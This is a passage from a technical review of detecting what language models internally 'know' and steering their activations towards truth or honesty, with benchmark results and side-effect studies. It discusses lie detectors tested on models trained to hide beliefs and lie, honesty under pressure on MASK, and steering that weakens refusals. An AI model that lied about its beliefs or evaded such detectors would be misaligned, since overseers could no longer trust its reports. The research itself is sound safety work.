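Educated people now reject every period belief that Sturgeon and colleagues counted as false. A probe that detected present-day opinion would therefore have given the same results as one that detected truth. No test can distinguish the two probes on questions where present-day opinion is right.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the cameras will show, and people use these predictions to choose its actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The system's internal state might then represent the theft, although people looking at the footage would believe the diamond was safe.

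To find out what the system knows, its developers train a second program, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the system's internals. They can train it only on cases that people can label. One possible reporter translates what the system knows, and another predicts what a person looking at the footage would think. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so the developers cannot tell from the training examples which one they have. The two reporters give different answers about the theft, which is the kind of case a reporter is built for.

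Mistaken labels make matters worse. If people label 1,000 statements and get 20 wrong, a probe that tracks truth perfectly will disagree with 20 labels, so training will favour a probe that tracks the labellers' opinion and agrees with all 1,000. Such mistakes are easy to make. Cheang and colleagues illustrate a correct association with the sentence "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The sentence is only an illustration, and their data came from Wikidata, but it shows that an association strong enough to mislead a model can also mislead the people who check it.

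A linear probe is too simple to compute human opinion itself, so it could detect that opinion only if the model already represented it. This is plausible for a model that learned by predicting what people write. Sturgeon and colleagues found a direction that separates what a character would endorse from what the character would reject, and it was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some evidence that a truth probe isn't just tracking a character's opinions, though it could still be tracking human opinion.

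### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet before it is treated as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on facts the model should know. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the signal tracks truth, because it can be tested only on settled facts, and many other properties coincide with truth on those facts, such as being "believed by most Westerners" or being easy to verify online.

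Coherence requires the readings for related statements to be consistent with one another. Burns and colleagues' search already required this of a statement and its negation, and rewording a statement should not change its reading either. Researchers can check coherence even on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But popular opinion can also be coherent, so this condition does not rule out a signal that tracks popular opinion instead of truth.

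Uniformity requires the same method of reading the internal state to work for cities, numbers and job applicants. Use requires the model to rely on that state when it produces text. For example, if someone pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Early probes did not handle negation coherently. Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that correlated with truth only in affirmative sentences. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that clever prompting alone cannot reveal what a model really thinks either, because the model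 can base its reply on anything in the prompt.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) reply with more favourable results in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They tested current models against the four conditions, using probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. Probes trained on varied data also found a direction that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

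This weakens the case that models have nothing like beliefs, but it is less useful to a developer than it seems. Steering shows that a direction can influence answers, but the model may not normally depend on that direction, as Ghosh found. A representation of educated opinion could also, in principle, meet all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and available on every subject, and a model trained on human writing would plausibly use it.

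### Tests before acting

If a developer counts the answers that a signal would fix and spoil, as on the logic test, the total can look good even when the signal spoils more answers than it fixes on popular misconceptions, because guesses about obscure subjects are more numerous and easier to catch. Developers should therefore keep a separate count for errors the model makes confidently about well-known subjects. They should also include questions that the labellers tend to get wrong but that a measurement or an original document can settle independently. If the signal matches the labellers' answers on those questions, it is tracking opinion rather than truth.

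The signal should still track truth when statements are negated, reworded or about new subjects, and under every persona that the product will use. It also has to pass a causal test, in which pushing it up or down moves the answers accordingly, and by more than a random push of the same size. The effect should extend to tasks that depend on the fact without asking about it, as in the umbrella example.

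Current probes do badly on stricter tests. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) argue that many earlier tests of lie detectors used models that had not been shown to believe the opposite of what they said. They trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning and from behaviour on new tasks. They also tested four detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that were prompted to lie. All four worked better on the more capable models. On the 13 trained models, however, both detectors that used hidden states did much worse, as did one that used output probabilities. Only the detector that used the written reasoning remained strong, partly because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to confirm the beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.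 A developer who overwrites an answer because the model "knows better" is therefore relying on an unsupported claim, unless the signal has proved reliable on questions like the ones users will ask.

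## How do internal corrections work, and how much do they improve answers?

Once a developer has a reliable signal, they still need to make the model's answer follow it. The oldest method pushes the hidden states in the same "truthful" direction for every question. Later methods calculate each push from the current hidden state.

### The same push for every question

Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method from Li and colleagues, works on attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and every head adds its output to the residual stream. To find the heads that matter, the researchers used TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. They made 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, and ran them through the model. They then trained a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes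 did no better than guessing. The best one, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, correctly classified 83.3 percent of the pairs it had not trained on.

The researchers kept the 48 best heads and left the rest alone. For each one they took the direction θ that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. As the model writes, the method adds a multiple of θ to the head's output at every token:

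x′ = x + Σ Q(a + ασθ)

Here x is the residual stream entering the layer, a is the normal output of one head, and Q is the matrix that converts that output into the residual stream's format. The sum runs over all the heads in the layer, with θ set to zero for those not on the list. σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, so α is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The researchers chose α = 15 for LLaMA-7B, which moves the output of each chosen head far outside its normal range, but they shifted fewer than one head in twenty.

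A weak push changes little, while a strong one makes the model reply "I have no comment" more often. TruthfulQA counts that reply as true, so a model could get a perfect truth score by always giving it. The test's main score therefore multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. This score rises and then falls as α, the strength of the push, increases. Li and colleagues see no single best value for α, and suggest that users most worried about falsehoods should set it higher and accept less helpful answers.

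For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The share of true answers rose by about as much, from 32.7 to 66.6 percent, so nearly all of the answers were still informative. For Vicuna, a similar model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 percent, but the combined score rose only from 51.5 to 74.0 percent, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 percent.

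Those scores are for answers the models wrote themselves. When the test instead checked whether a true answer ranked first among several given ones, Alpaca improved only from 27.8 to 31.9 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from changing how the model answers, and less from changing which answer it ranks as most likely. Without further tuning, the same directions also raised LLaMA-7B's scores on other ranking tests, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on real search queries and from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions.

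The choice of direction mattered a lot. Steering LLaMA-7B along the difference between averages gave a combined score of 42.3 percent, compared with 34.8 percent using the probe's weights, 31.2 percent using a random direction and 30.5 percent without steering.

Because α, σ and θ are fixed, the method adds the same vector to a layer every time. A developer can store that vector in the model's weights, so the correction takes almost no extra computation. But the vector is also the same for every question. In the Volvo case, it would push the model towards the state it tends to be in when it reads true answers, not specifically towards "Volvo Buses" and away from "BMW". The later layers would then determine the answer.

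In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt the strength to the question, because the model answered some questions correctly only with a weak push and others only with a strong one. Their method, LITO, generates five answers with α at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. A small network then uses the hidden states behind the answers to classify each one as right or wrong. LITO returns the answer the model was most confident in among those classified as right, or "I have no comment" if there are none. This reply is the best outcome for a question such as "What flag is red and has a gold star?", which the model got wrong at every strength.

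They scored LITO by the geometric mean of two numbers:

score = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

Accuracy counts right answers, while truthfulness also counts abstentions. On real search queries, LITO raised Llama2-Chat-7B's score from 29.2 to 38.8, while the best single intervention strength, picked with hindsight, reached 31.7. On TruthfulQA, LITO did no better than the best single strength (49.6 against 49.9).

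This score can rise even if the model gets no more answers right. A model that gets 40 questions in 100 right and the others wrong scores 40. If it abstains on 30 of the 60 it would have got wrong, its truthfulness becomes 70 percent and its score rises to 53. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that LITO gives up some accuracy to gain truthfulness. It also takes five times as long to run, and it works more by filtering out errors than by correcting them.

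### Making the choice match the knowledge

Park and colleagues designed KAPPA ("Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment") for multiple-choice questions, and it calculates a new push for every question. It uses two probes that read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and give each option a score. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the choice probe predicts the option the model is about to pick.

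KAPPA then looks for a new hidden state h′, as close as possible to the old one, in which the choice scores equal the knowledge scores:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to Cᵀh′ + c = Rᵀh + r

Each column of C is the choice probe's direction for one option. The columns of R are the knowledge probe's directions for the right option. The lists c and r contain the probes' constants.

The shortest change must lie entirely along the choice directions, because any other movement would make it longer without affecting the choice scores. So h′ = h + Cm for some list of amounts m. Putting this into the condition gives CᵀCm = (Rᵀh + r) − (Cᵀh + c), and solving for m gives the correction:

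h′ = h + C(CᵀC)⁻¹[(Rᵀh + r) − (Cᵀh + c)]

The term in square brackets measures how much the two probes disagree. If they agree exactly, the term is zero and the hidden state doesn't change.

Here is an example with a hidden state of only three numbers. There are two options, A and B, so each probe needs just one direction, and a positive reading means A while a negative one means B. Let the hidden state be (2, −1, 5), the choice direction (1, 0, 0) and the knowledge direction (0, 1, 0), with no constants. The choice reading is 2, so the model is about to pick A. The knowledge reading is −1, so B is probably right. The disagreement is −1 − 2 = −3, and the correction adds −3 times the choice direction:

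(2, −1, 5) − 3 × (1, 0, 0) = (−1, −1, 5)

The choice reading is now −1, so the answer flips to B, and the other two numbers are untouched.

In their main experiments, Park and colleagues set the choice reading to a multiple of the knowledge reading instead of making the two equal. The multiple was 30 when they changed a single layer and 10 when they changed three or six. With a factor of 10, the corrected state in the example would be (−10, −1, 5). The correction also changes the state when the probes already agree on the option, because it still has to enlarge the choice reading.

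Such force may be necessary because later layers keep computing after the correction and can restore the original choice. On TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched the knowledge probe 61.8 percent of the time without correction, 64.0 percent with a factor of 30, and only 68.3 percent with a factor of 80. The choice probe predicts this model's answers well, but the model seems to depend only partly on the direction the probe reads. Ghosh's distinction between a signal that can be read and one that the model uses applies to choices as well as to truth.

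### Results on multiple-choice questions

How much KAPPA can improve accuracy depends on how much more accurate the knowledge probe is than the model's own answers. This gap, in percentage points, varied widely between tests.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about age | 9.3 | 29.3 |
| BBQ, stereotypes about religion | 0.7 | 10.6 |
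| Three reasoning tests | 2.5 to 5.1 | 3.9 to 5.5 |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Four other knowledge tests | −0.3 to 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.2 |

The gaps are near zero on most knowledge tests, but Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap on facts. This is probably because their models had to produce a name unaided, which is much harder than recognising it among four options.

The gaps on BBQ, a test of social bias, call for some caution. About half of its questions give too little information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama picked that option in only 13 to 27 percent of cases, while the probes picked it in 38 to 51 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that the model overrides what it has encoded because it favors definite answers. But some of the gap may arise because a probe trained on thousands of BBQ questions learns how often "undetermined" is correct, information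 the model was not given.

On TruthfulQA, KAPPA improved every model, but by very different amounts. These figures are for corrections in six layers.

| Model | Unmodified | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 61.4% | 78.7% | 22% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% | 43% |

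The largest model tested, Qwen3 32B, was still 9.6 points behind its probe, and a strong correction in one layer raised its accuracy from 79.5 to 84.0 percent. An ordinary steering vector, made from the average difference between right and wrong options, brought Llama 3.1 8B to 62.3 percent and Qwen 2.5 7B to 61.1 percent. Calculating the correction separately for each question therefore added another 11 points on Llama but only 3 on Qwen 2.5.

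KAPPA copies the probe's mistakes along with its knowledge. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3 14B got 63.5 percent right and its probe got 56.6 percent. Correcting one layer brought the model's answers closer to the probe's, as intended, but accuracy fell to 53.0 percent. Llama lost 3.5 points on the social science part of MMLU, where the probe had no advantage over the model, when the correction covered six layers. Developers therefore need to establish that the probe is more accurate than the model on the relevant questions before they apply a correction.

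Probes trained on one test mostly don't transfer to another. When Park and colleagues tried this, the benefit was usually small, and the correction sometimes did harm. The transfers that succeeded were between tests that call on similar skills. Probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement on the BBQ age questions by 5.7 points, even though one test had four numbered options and the other had three lettered ones, so the probes pick up something more general than a preference for a certain symbol. But a chatbot gets questions of every kind, and its developer would need a way to decide which probes to use for each.

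### Results in free text

Because most people do not ask chatbots multiple-choice questions, Park and colleagues removed the options and applied the multiple-choice correction at every token while Qwen 2.5 7B wrote its own answer. Accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.2 percent on TruthfulQA, barely changed on the BBQ age questions, and fell from 91.6 to 90.7 percent on GSM8k.

The same model that scored 91.6 percent in free text, where it could write out its working, got only 47.8 percent on the multiple-choice version, where it had to pick an option at once. KAPPA raised the multiple-choice score to 49.6 percent at best. On problems like these, being able to write out its working raised the model's score by some 40 points, compared with about 2 for the correction.

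A medical experiment had a similarly modest result, although the model's internal signal was much clearer. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged that 144 of them involved a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of those 144 in its written replies, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

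The researchers then steered the model along the direction from hazards it had missed to hazards it had caught. At low strength, this corrected five misses but made the model miss five hazards it had previously caught. Steering in a random direction at the same strength corrected seven misses. At ten times that strength, steering in the original direction corrected 19 of 79 misses (24 percent) and lost 4 of 65 correct detections (6 percent). This would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 of 144 (45 percent) to 80 (56 percent).

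Other methods did worse. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into thousands of features, and found 3,695 associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed no verdicts. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model built around 33,732 named medical concepts that a developer can turn up or down. Turning off the concepts most closely tied to the hazard fixed 17 of 85 misses but undid 25 of 47 detections, and turning off random concepts had much the same effect.

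The evidence from Basu and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that this kind of steering has fundamental limits. They got their 53-point gap by subtracting a detection rate of 45 percent from an AUC of 98 percent, which are different quantities. They marked replies by searching for keywords, so a reply that urged prompt care in other words could count as a miss. Most importantly, their steering direction was different from the one that separated hazards from harmless cases so well (the cosine similarity between the two was 0.50), and they applied the same push to every case, whether or not the probe had flagged it. KAPPA, by contrast, roughly uses the probe's result for each case. Still, KAPPA closed only a quarter of the gap on Qwen 2.5 7B, the model Basu and colleagues used, so a probe's accuracy seems to be a poor guide to how much a push will change the answer.

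Long chains of reasoning bring a further difficulty, because there is no finished answer to read while the model is still working. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict partway through a solution whether it would end in the right answer. Probes that read the hidden state at arbitrary tokens were right about 55 percent of the time. Reading only at the ends of sentences raised this to about 69 percent, and training separate probes for different types of reasoning step raised it to about 78 percent.

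Timing mattered even more. The researchers restarted the model from different points in wrong solutions and counted a point as recoverable if at least one of several new continuations reached the right answer. In the first fifth of a solution, 62.9 percent of points were recoverable, compared with 24.9 percent in the last fifth. The figure was 58.3 percent where the model was very uncertain about the next token and at most 12.3 percent where it was confident.

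A plain difference between averages also turned out to be a risky steering direction here. Correct reasoning got a push 39 percent as strong as incorrect reasoning did, although it needed none. Wang and colleagues adjust the direction for the variation within each group:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average hidden states of right and wrong reasoning, and the matrix Σ measures how much hidden states vary among right solutions and among wrong ones. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which hidden states vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Their method, DynaSteer, applies this push only where the model is uncertain, weakens it as the solution progresses, and can go back to rewrite a step. They report better results than earlier methods on mathematics problems and some benefit on programming tasks. KAPPA's small loss on GSM8k, where it intervened at every token,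 fits their finding that a correction should leave most of the reasoning unchanged.

### Steering towards honesty

The methods described so far try to make a model's answers correct. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) tried to make models more honest, and tested their method on the MASK benchmark. MASK first uses a neutral question about a fact to find out what a model takes to be true. It then puts the model under pressure to say otherwise and checks whether its statement still matches the earlier answer.

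The researchers ran pairs of prompts through each model, one telling it to act as if it were honest and the other as if it were dishonest. The main direction along which the two sets of hidden states differed became the steering vector for that layer. They then spread the push over the whole depth of the model, strongest at a central layer μ and weaker on either side:

α(l) = exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

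In a 32-layer model, if the push is centred on layer 16 with a width σ of 4, that layer gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61 percent of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14 percent.

| Honesty score on MASK | No steering | One layer | Spread over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
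| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Spreading the steering across layers made all seven models more honest, and six of them improved more than they did with single-layer steering. Steering a single layer made the two larger Qwen models less honest. The total amount of steering does not explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.3 when Góral and colleagues spread the steering evenly over all the layers. When they concentrated the same total in a block around the best layer, it scored 11.9, well below the unsteered model.

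The scores are probably slightly too high, since the researchers tuned the settings on a quarter of MASK and then reported results for all of it. Even so, 38.0 is a low honesty score. The experiment also doesn't test cases like the Volvo one, where nobody is pressing the model to say "BMW". The steering direction comes from instructions to act honestly or dishonestly, so it should help most when a model would give the right answer if asked neutrally.

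### Middle layers or the last threshold?

Park and colleagues locate the fault inside the network. They find that, from the middle layers onwards, the network represents the right option along one set of directions and the model's choice along another. On the logic test, Villuri and colleagues found that most of the model's internal verdict reached the output scores but was then lost because the decision threshold was in the wrong place. If that is the usual pattern, recalibrating the output would provide most of the improvement, and a developer could leave the hidden states alone.

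Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups prepared their tests. Park and colleagues tried 32 prompt formats for each model and kept the one whose answers were spread most evenly over the options. They also showed each question with its options in several orders. These steps remove most of a model's general preference for one option before the measurement starts. Villuri and colleagues found this kind of preference in the model that always said YES.

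The models and questions differed too. The misplaced threshold had disappeared by 4B parameters, the size of the smallest model in Park and colleagues' experiments. At that size, the probe had almost no advantage on the logic test but was 22 points ahead on TruthfulQA. The wrong options on TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, which a model may favour whatever letter or number they appear under. Moving a threshold for option 1 or option 2 can't fix that, because the misconception's position varies from question to question.

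Park and colleagues' geometric evidence for a fault inside the network is weaker than it looks. The angle between the knowledge directions and the choice directions is 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and close to 90 in the late ones, which is about what random directions would give. But perpendicular directions can carry the same information, so these angles don't show that the knowledge never reaches the choice. If the first two numbers of every hidden state were equal, the two readings in the worked example would always agree, even though their directions are perpendicular.

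Something similar happened on the logic test in the 4B model. The direction that sets the margin between YES and NO was about 75 degrees from the line joining the average valid and invalid hidden states, yet it separated valid from invalid conclusions as well as the best probe direction did. Park and colleagues also find that the knowledge and choice readings remain clearly related across questions. Their stronger evidence comes from eight tests, in which larger angles went with larger gaps. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though the Qwen result could be due to chance.

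A successful correction does not show where the error arises, either. KAPPA improved Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA answers by intervening around the 19th of its 28 layers, but that intervention could be compensating for an error that arises in the 28th.

Neither group compared steering hidden states with recalibrating output scores. Villuri and colleagues did not steer hidden states, and Park and colleagues compared KAPPA only with other ways of steering and decoding. A direct test would be to fit a correction to Llama 3.1 8B's scores for the four options in TruthfulQA, using the same training questions as the probe. If accuracy came close to KAPPA's 73.5 percent, there would be little reason to change the hidden states. If it stayed near 56.7 percent, the right option must have been lost before the output, and only a method with access to the inside of the model could recover it.

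## What else changes when a model is corrected internally?

A correction that changes a model's answers will sometimes change right ones. Suppose the model is right with frequency a, and the correction repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

which is an improvement only if

b < r(1 − a)/a

Suppose the correction fixes 40 percent of wrong answers. A model that is right 57 percent of the time, as Llama 3.1 8B was on TruthfulQA, becomes more accurate as long as the correction spoils less than 30 percent of its right answers. A model that is right 95 percent of the time becomes more accurate only if the correction spoils less than about 2 percent of its right answers.

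Internal correction has less room to help a better model, which has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. In 1,000 answers, the weaker model makes 430 errors and the correction repairs 172 of them. The stronger model makes 50 errors and the correction repairs 20, so it causes a net loss if it spoils 21 of the 950 right answers. The repair rate may also fall if the remaining errors are mostly confident misconceptions, which probes have trouble detecting.

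Solving the inequality for a, the model's accuracy, shows that a correction does net harm once a exceeds r/(r + b), so a developer should stop at that point.

### Acting only on disagreement

The balance of repaired and spoiled answers looks better if the correction acts only when the internal signal disagrees with the model's answer, because right answers that match the signal stay unchanged. On a yes-or-no question, every override either repairs an answer or spoils one, so the signal only has to be right in more than half of the disagreements to raise accuracy. On the logic test, the 4B model's probe would have spoiled roughly 30 answers, or 2.7 percent of the model's right ones, which is below the limit of 4.7 percent.

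A detector may trigger on the wrong cases, and a push may not lead to the intended answer. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tested this on AI agents deciding whether to call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. Their detector reads the hidden state and applies a push only when it identifies one of the model's common errors.

In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the detector fired on 200 wrong decisions and 93 right ones. The push repaired 107 of the wrong decisions, turned 46 into different errors and left 47 unchanged. It also spoiled 52 of the 93 right ones. Raising the detector's confidence threshold to 0.9 did not help, because the push still spoiled more than half of the right decisions it was applied to.

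The correction fixed 38 percent of the model's errors but made 20 percent of its right decisions wrong. The net gain was still 55 decisions, because the model was right in only 264 of 548 cases to begin with. At the same rates, the correction would do net harm to any model that is right more than about 66 percent of the time.

The same approach worked much better on Qwen3-8B, where it repaired 38 decisions and spoiled none. But it was applied to only six decisions that were already right, so the spoiling rate for such decisions could be as high as 39 percent. Li and Li also tried shifting this model's output scores instead of its hidden states, a comparison missing from the work on KAPPA and the logic test. This gained a net 35 decisions, compared with 38 for steering. Steering caused a different error in fewer decisions (14 versus 21), but that difference could be due to chance. On this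 task, steering the hidden states had very little advantage over shifting the output scores.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a gated correction that turned 12.6 percent of wrong medical answers into safe ones. At that rate, a model that is right 90 percent of the time would see no net gain if the correction also spoiled 1.4 percent of its right answers. Limiting the correction to a window of 64 tokens preserved 93 percent of the repairs, so a developer may not need to steer a whole reply.

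### Steering compared with a prompt

A correction can pass this test on the questions it targets and still change how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, a set of 15 measures covering both intended changes and side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method was used to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored how clearly the concept appeared from 0 to 2, and eleven other measures tracked side effects, including those on fluency, exam questions, mathematics, social bias and refusals.

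The method to beat was a steering prompt, a short text that tells the model to bring in the concept. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing more side effects on average. For methods with adjustable strength, the effect and the side effects generally grew together. These are some of the results for the smaller model on English instructions, each on a scale of 0 to 2:

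| Method | Change in concept score | Change in relevance | Change in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Difference between averages | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 |

The last row is the kind of direction that Inference-Time Intervention uses, and it lost almost as much relevance as it gained in effect.

The overall ranking could depend on giving all eleven side effects equal weight. To check, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 percent of them, on both models, no other method beat the prompt. When they drew weights that fell mostly on a few side effects, that figure dropped to 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger one.

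These results are only indirect evidence about truth corrections, because the targets were general concepts. Forcing a concept into an answer about something else almost inevitably makes the answer less relevant, whereas a successful truth correction should make it more relevant. It is also easy to name a concept in a prompt, but a developer can't put "Volvo Buses" in a prompt without already knowing the answer. These results don't show whether a general request for accuracy would work as well.

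A finding about languages probably carries over better. When the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, most methods made the model express the concept about as strongly as in English. But for 11 of 13 methods on the smaller model, steering reduced relevance more than it had in English, so testing only in English would underestimate the damage.

### Steering against hallucination

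Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, come closer to truth corrections, because hallucination was one of their targets. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the results on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. If y is a model's normal score on a dataset and y′ its score when steered, their measure of side effects is

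√(average of (y′ − y)²)

taken over all the datasets outside the target area. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling out.

Reasoning barely changed, with average side effects below 2 points. Social behaviour, which includes flattering the user, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations, changed the most. In the worst case, a score worsened by 76 percent. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions, by 25 percent to the right in one model and 28 percent to the left in another, so a developer who had checked only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

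Siu and colleagues report that side effects were generally small when steering reduced hallucination, but steering often failed to reduce it by much. They measured success as the share of the possible remaining improvement that a method achieved. For hallucination, this score was larger than the side-effect score in only two of 15 combinations of method and model. In four, it was negative, meaning that the models hallucinated more.

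A simple filter reduced side effects by discarding any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without it, the side effects often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases also helped, but not always. Even with this restriction, steering Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it was given made it much more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

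### Forecasting the side effects

Testing every behaviour for every possible correction takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which behaviours a correction is likely to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using a list of 67 behaviours that includes concision, thoroughness and refusal. They generated about 128,000 steered replies from each of three models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

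Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs tested showed a statistically clear effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by only about 0.007. About 64 percent of the variation lay on a single axis from elaborate to terse replies, so a correction that makes a model wordier will probably change many other things too.

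Developers commonly try to predict how steering one trait will affect another by checking whether the two steering directions point the same way. That check explained at most 23 percent of the variation in the effects. It must predict the same effect whichever trait is steered, but the real effects often differed. In 18 to 26 percent of the pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A truth direction that is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction may therefore still weaken refusals.

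Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour i and the affected behaviour j differently:

forecast = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector, and rⱼ contains the weights of a probe that reads a later layer for the other behaviour. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer will affect that later layer. The researchers fitted both W and the probes on fewer than 2,100 unsteered replies per model.

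For the effects it ranked as largest, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. But the correlation between forecast and measured effects was only 0.27 to 0.39, while repeated measurements agreed with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. The forecasts are therefore good enough to help decide what to test first, but they can't replace the tests. Knowing which behaviours steering tends to disturb predicted the size of an effect better than the method did.

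### One direction, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that pushing a model harder along a direction doesn't always produce more of the same effect, and that adding two directions together can change what each does. Much of the appeal of a truth direction rests on assuming otherwise. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, depending only on the vector's strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

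If a truth direction can behave this way, a developer can learn little about its effect at one strength from testing it at another. This matters for corrections that adapt to the question. KAPPA's push grows with the disagreement between its two probes, so users would encounter strengths that the developer may never have tried. LITO generates answers at five strengths and treats them as weaker and stronger versions of the same correction, though their effects may differ in kind.

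However, Hewitt searched specifically for vectors with this property, so finding them does not show that ordinary steering vectors share it. Hewitt rejects the objection that a vector made from average differences is more natural than one made by optimisation, arguing that averages of hidden states are odd objects too, and challenges anyone who disagrees to define "natural". Better evidence on the other side comes from Ong and colleagues, who used average differences and found that behaviour changed almost in proportion to steering strength. But they stayed within a range where the text remained sound, whereas Inference-Time Intervention pushes attention heads far outside their normal range. The idea of a clean truth direction still holds approximately for modest pushes, but a developer has to check it for each vector.

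### One setting for every conversation

A developer can't retune a correction for each conversation, so *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps each steering method at one fixed strength through three tests. The method has to control the behaviour it targets, preserve the model's other abilities, and keep working when the prompt changes.

They report a full set of verdicts for steering refusals on four models, using Inference-Time Intervention and Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the average difference between contrasting answers. All eight combinations of method and model failed the control gate, and only one passed the robustness gate. Inference-Time Intervention also failed the abilities gate on every model, while Contrastive Activation Addition passed it on all four.

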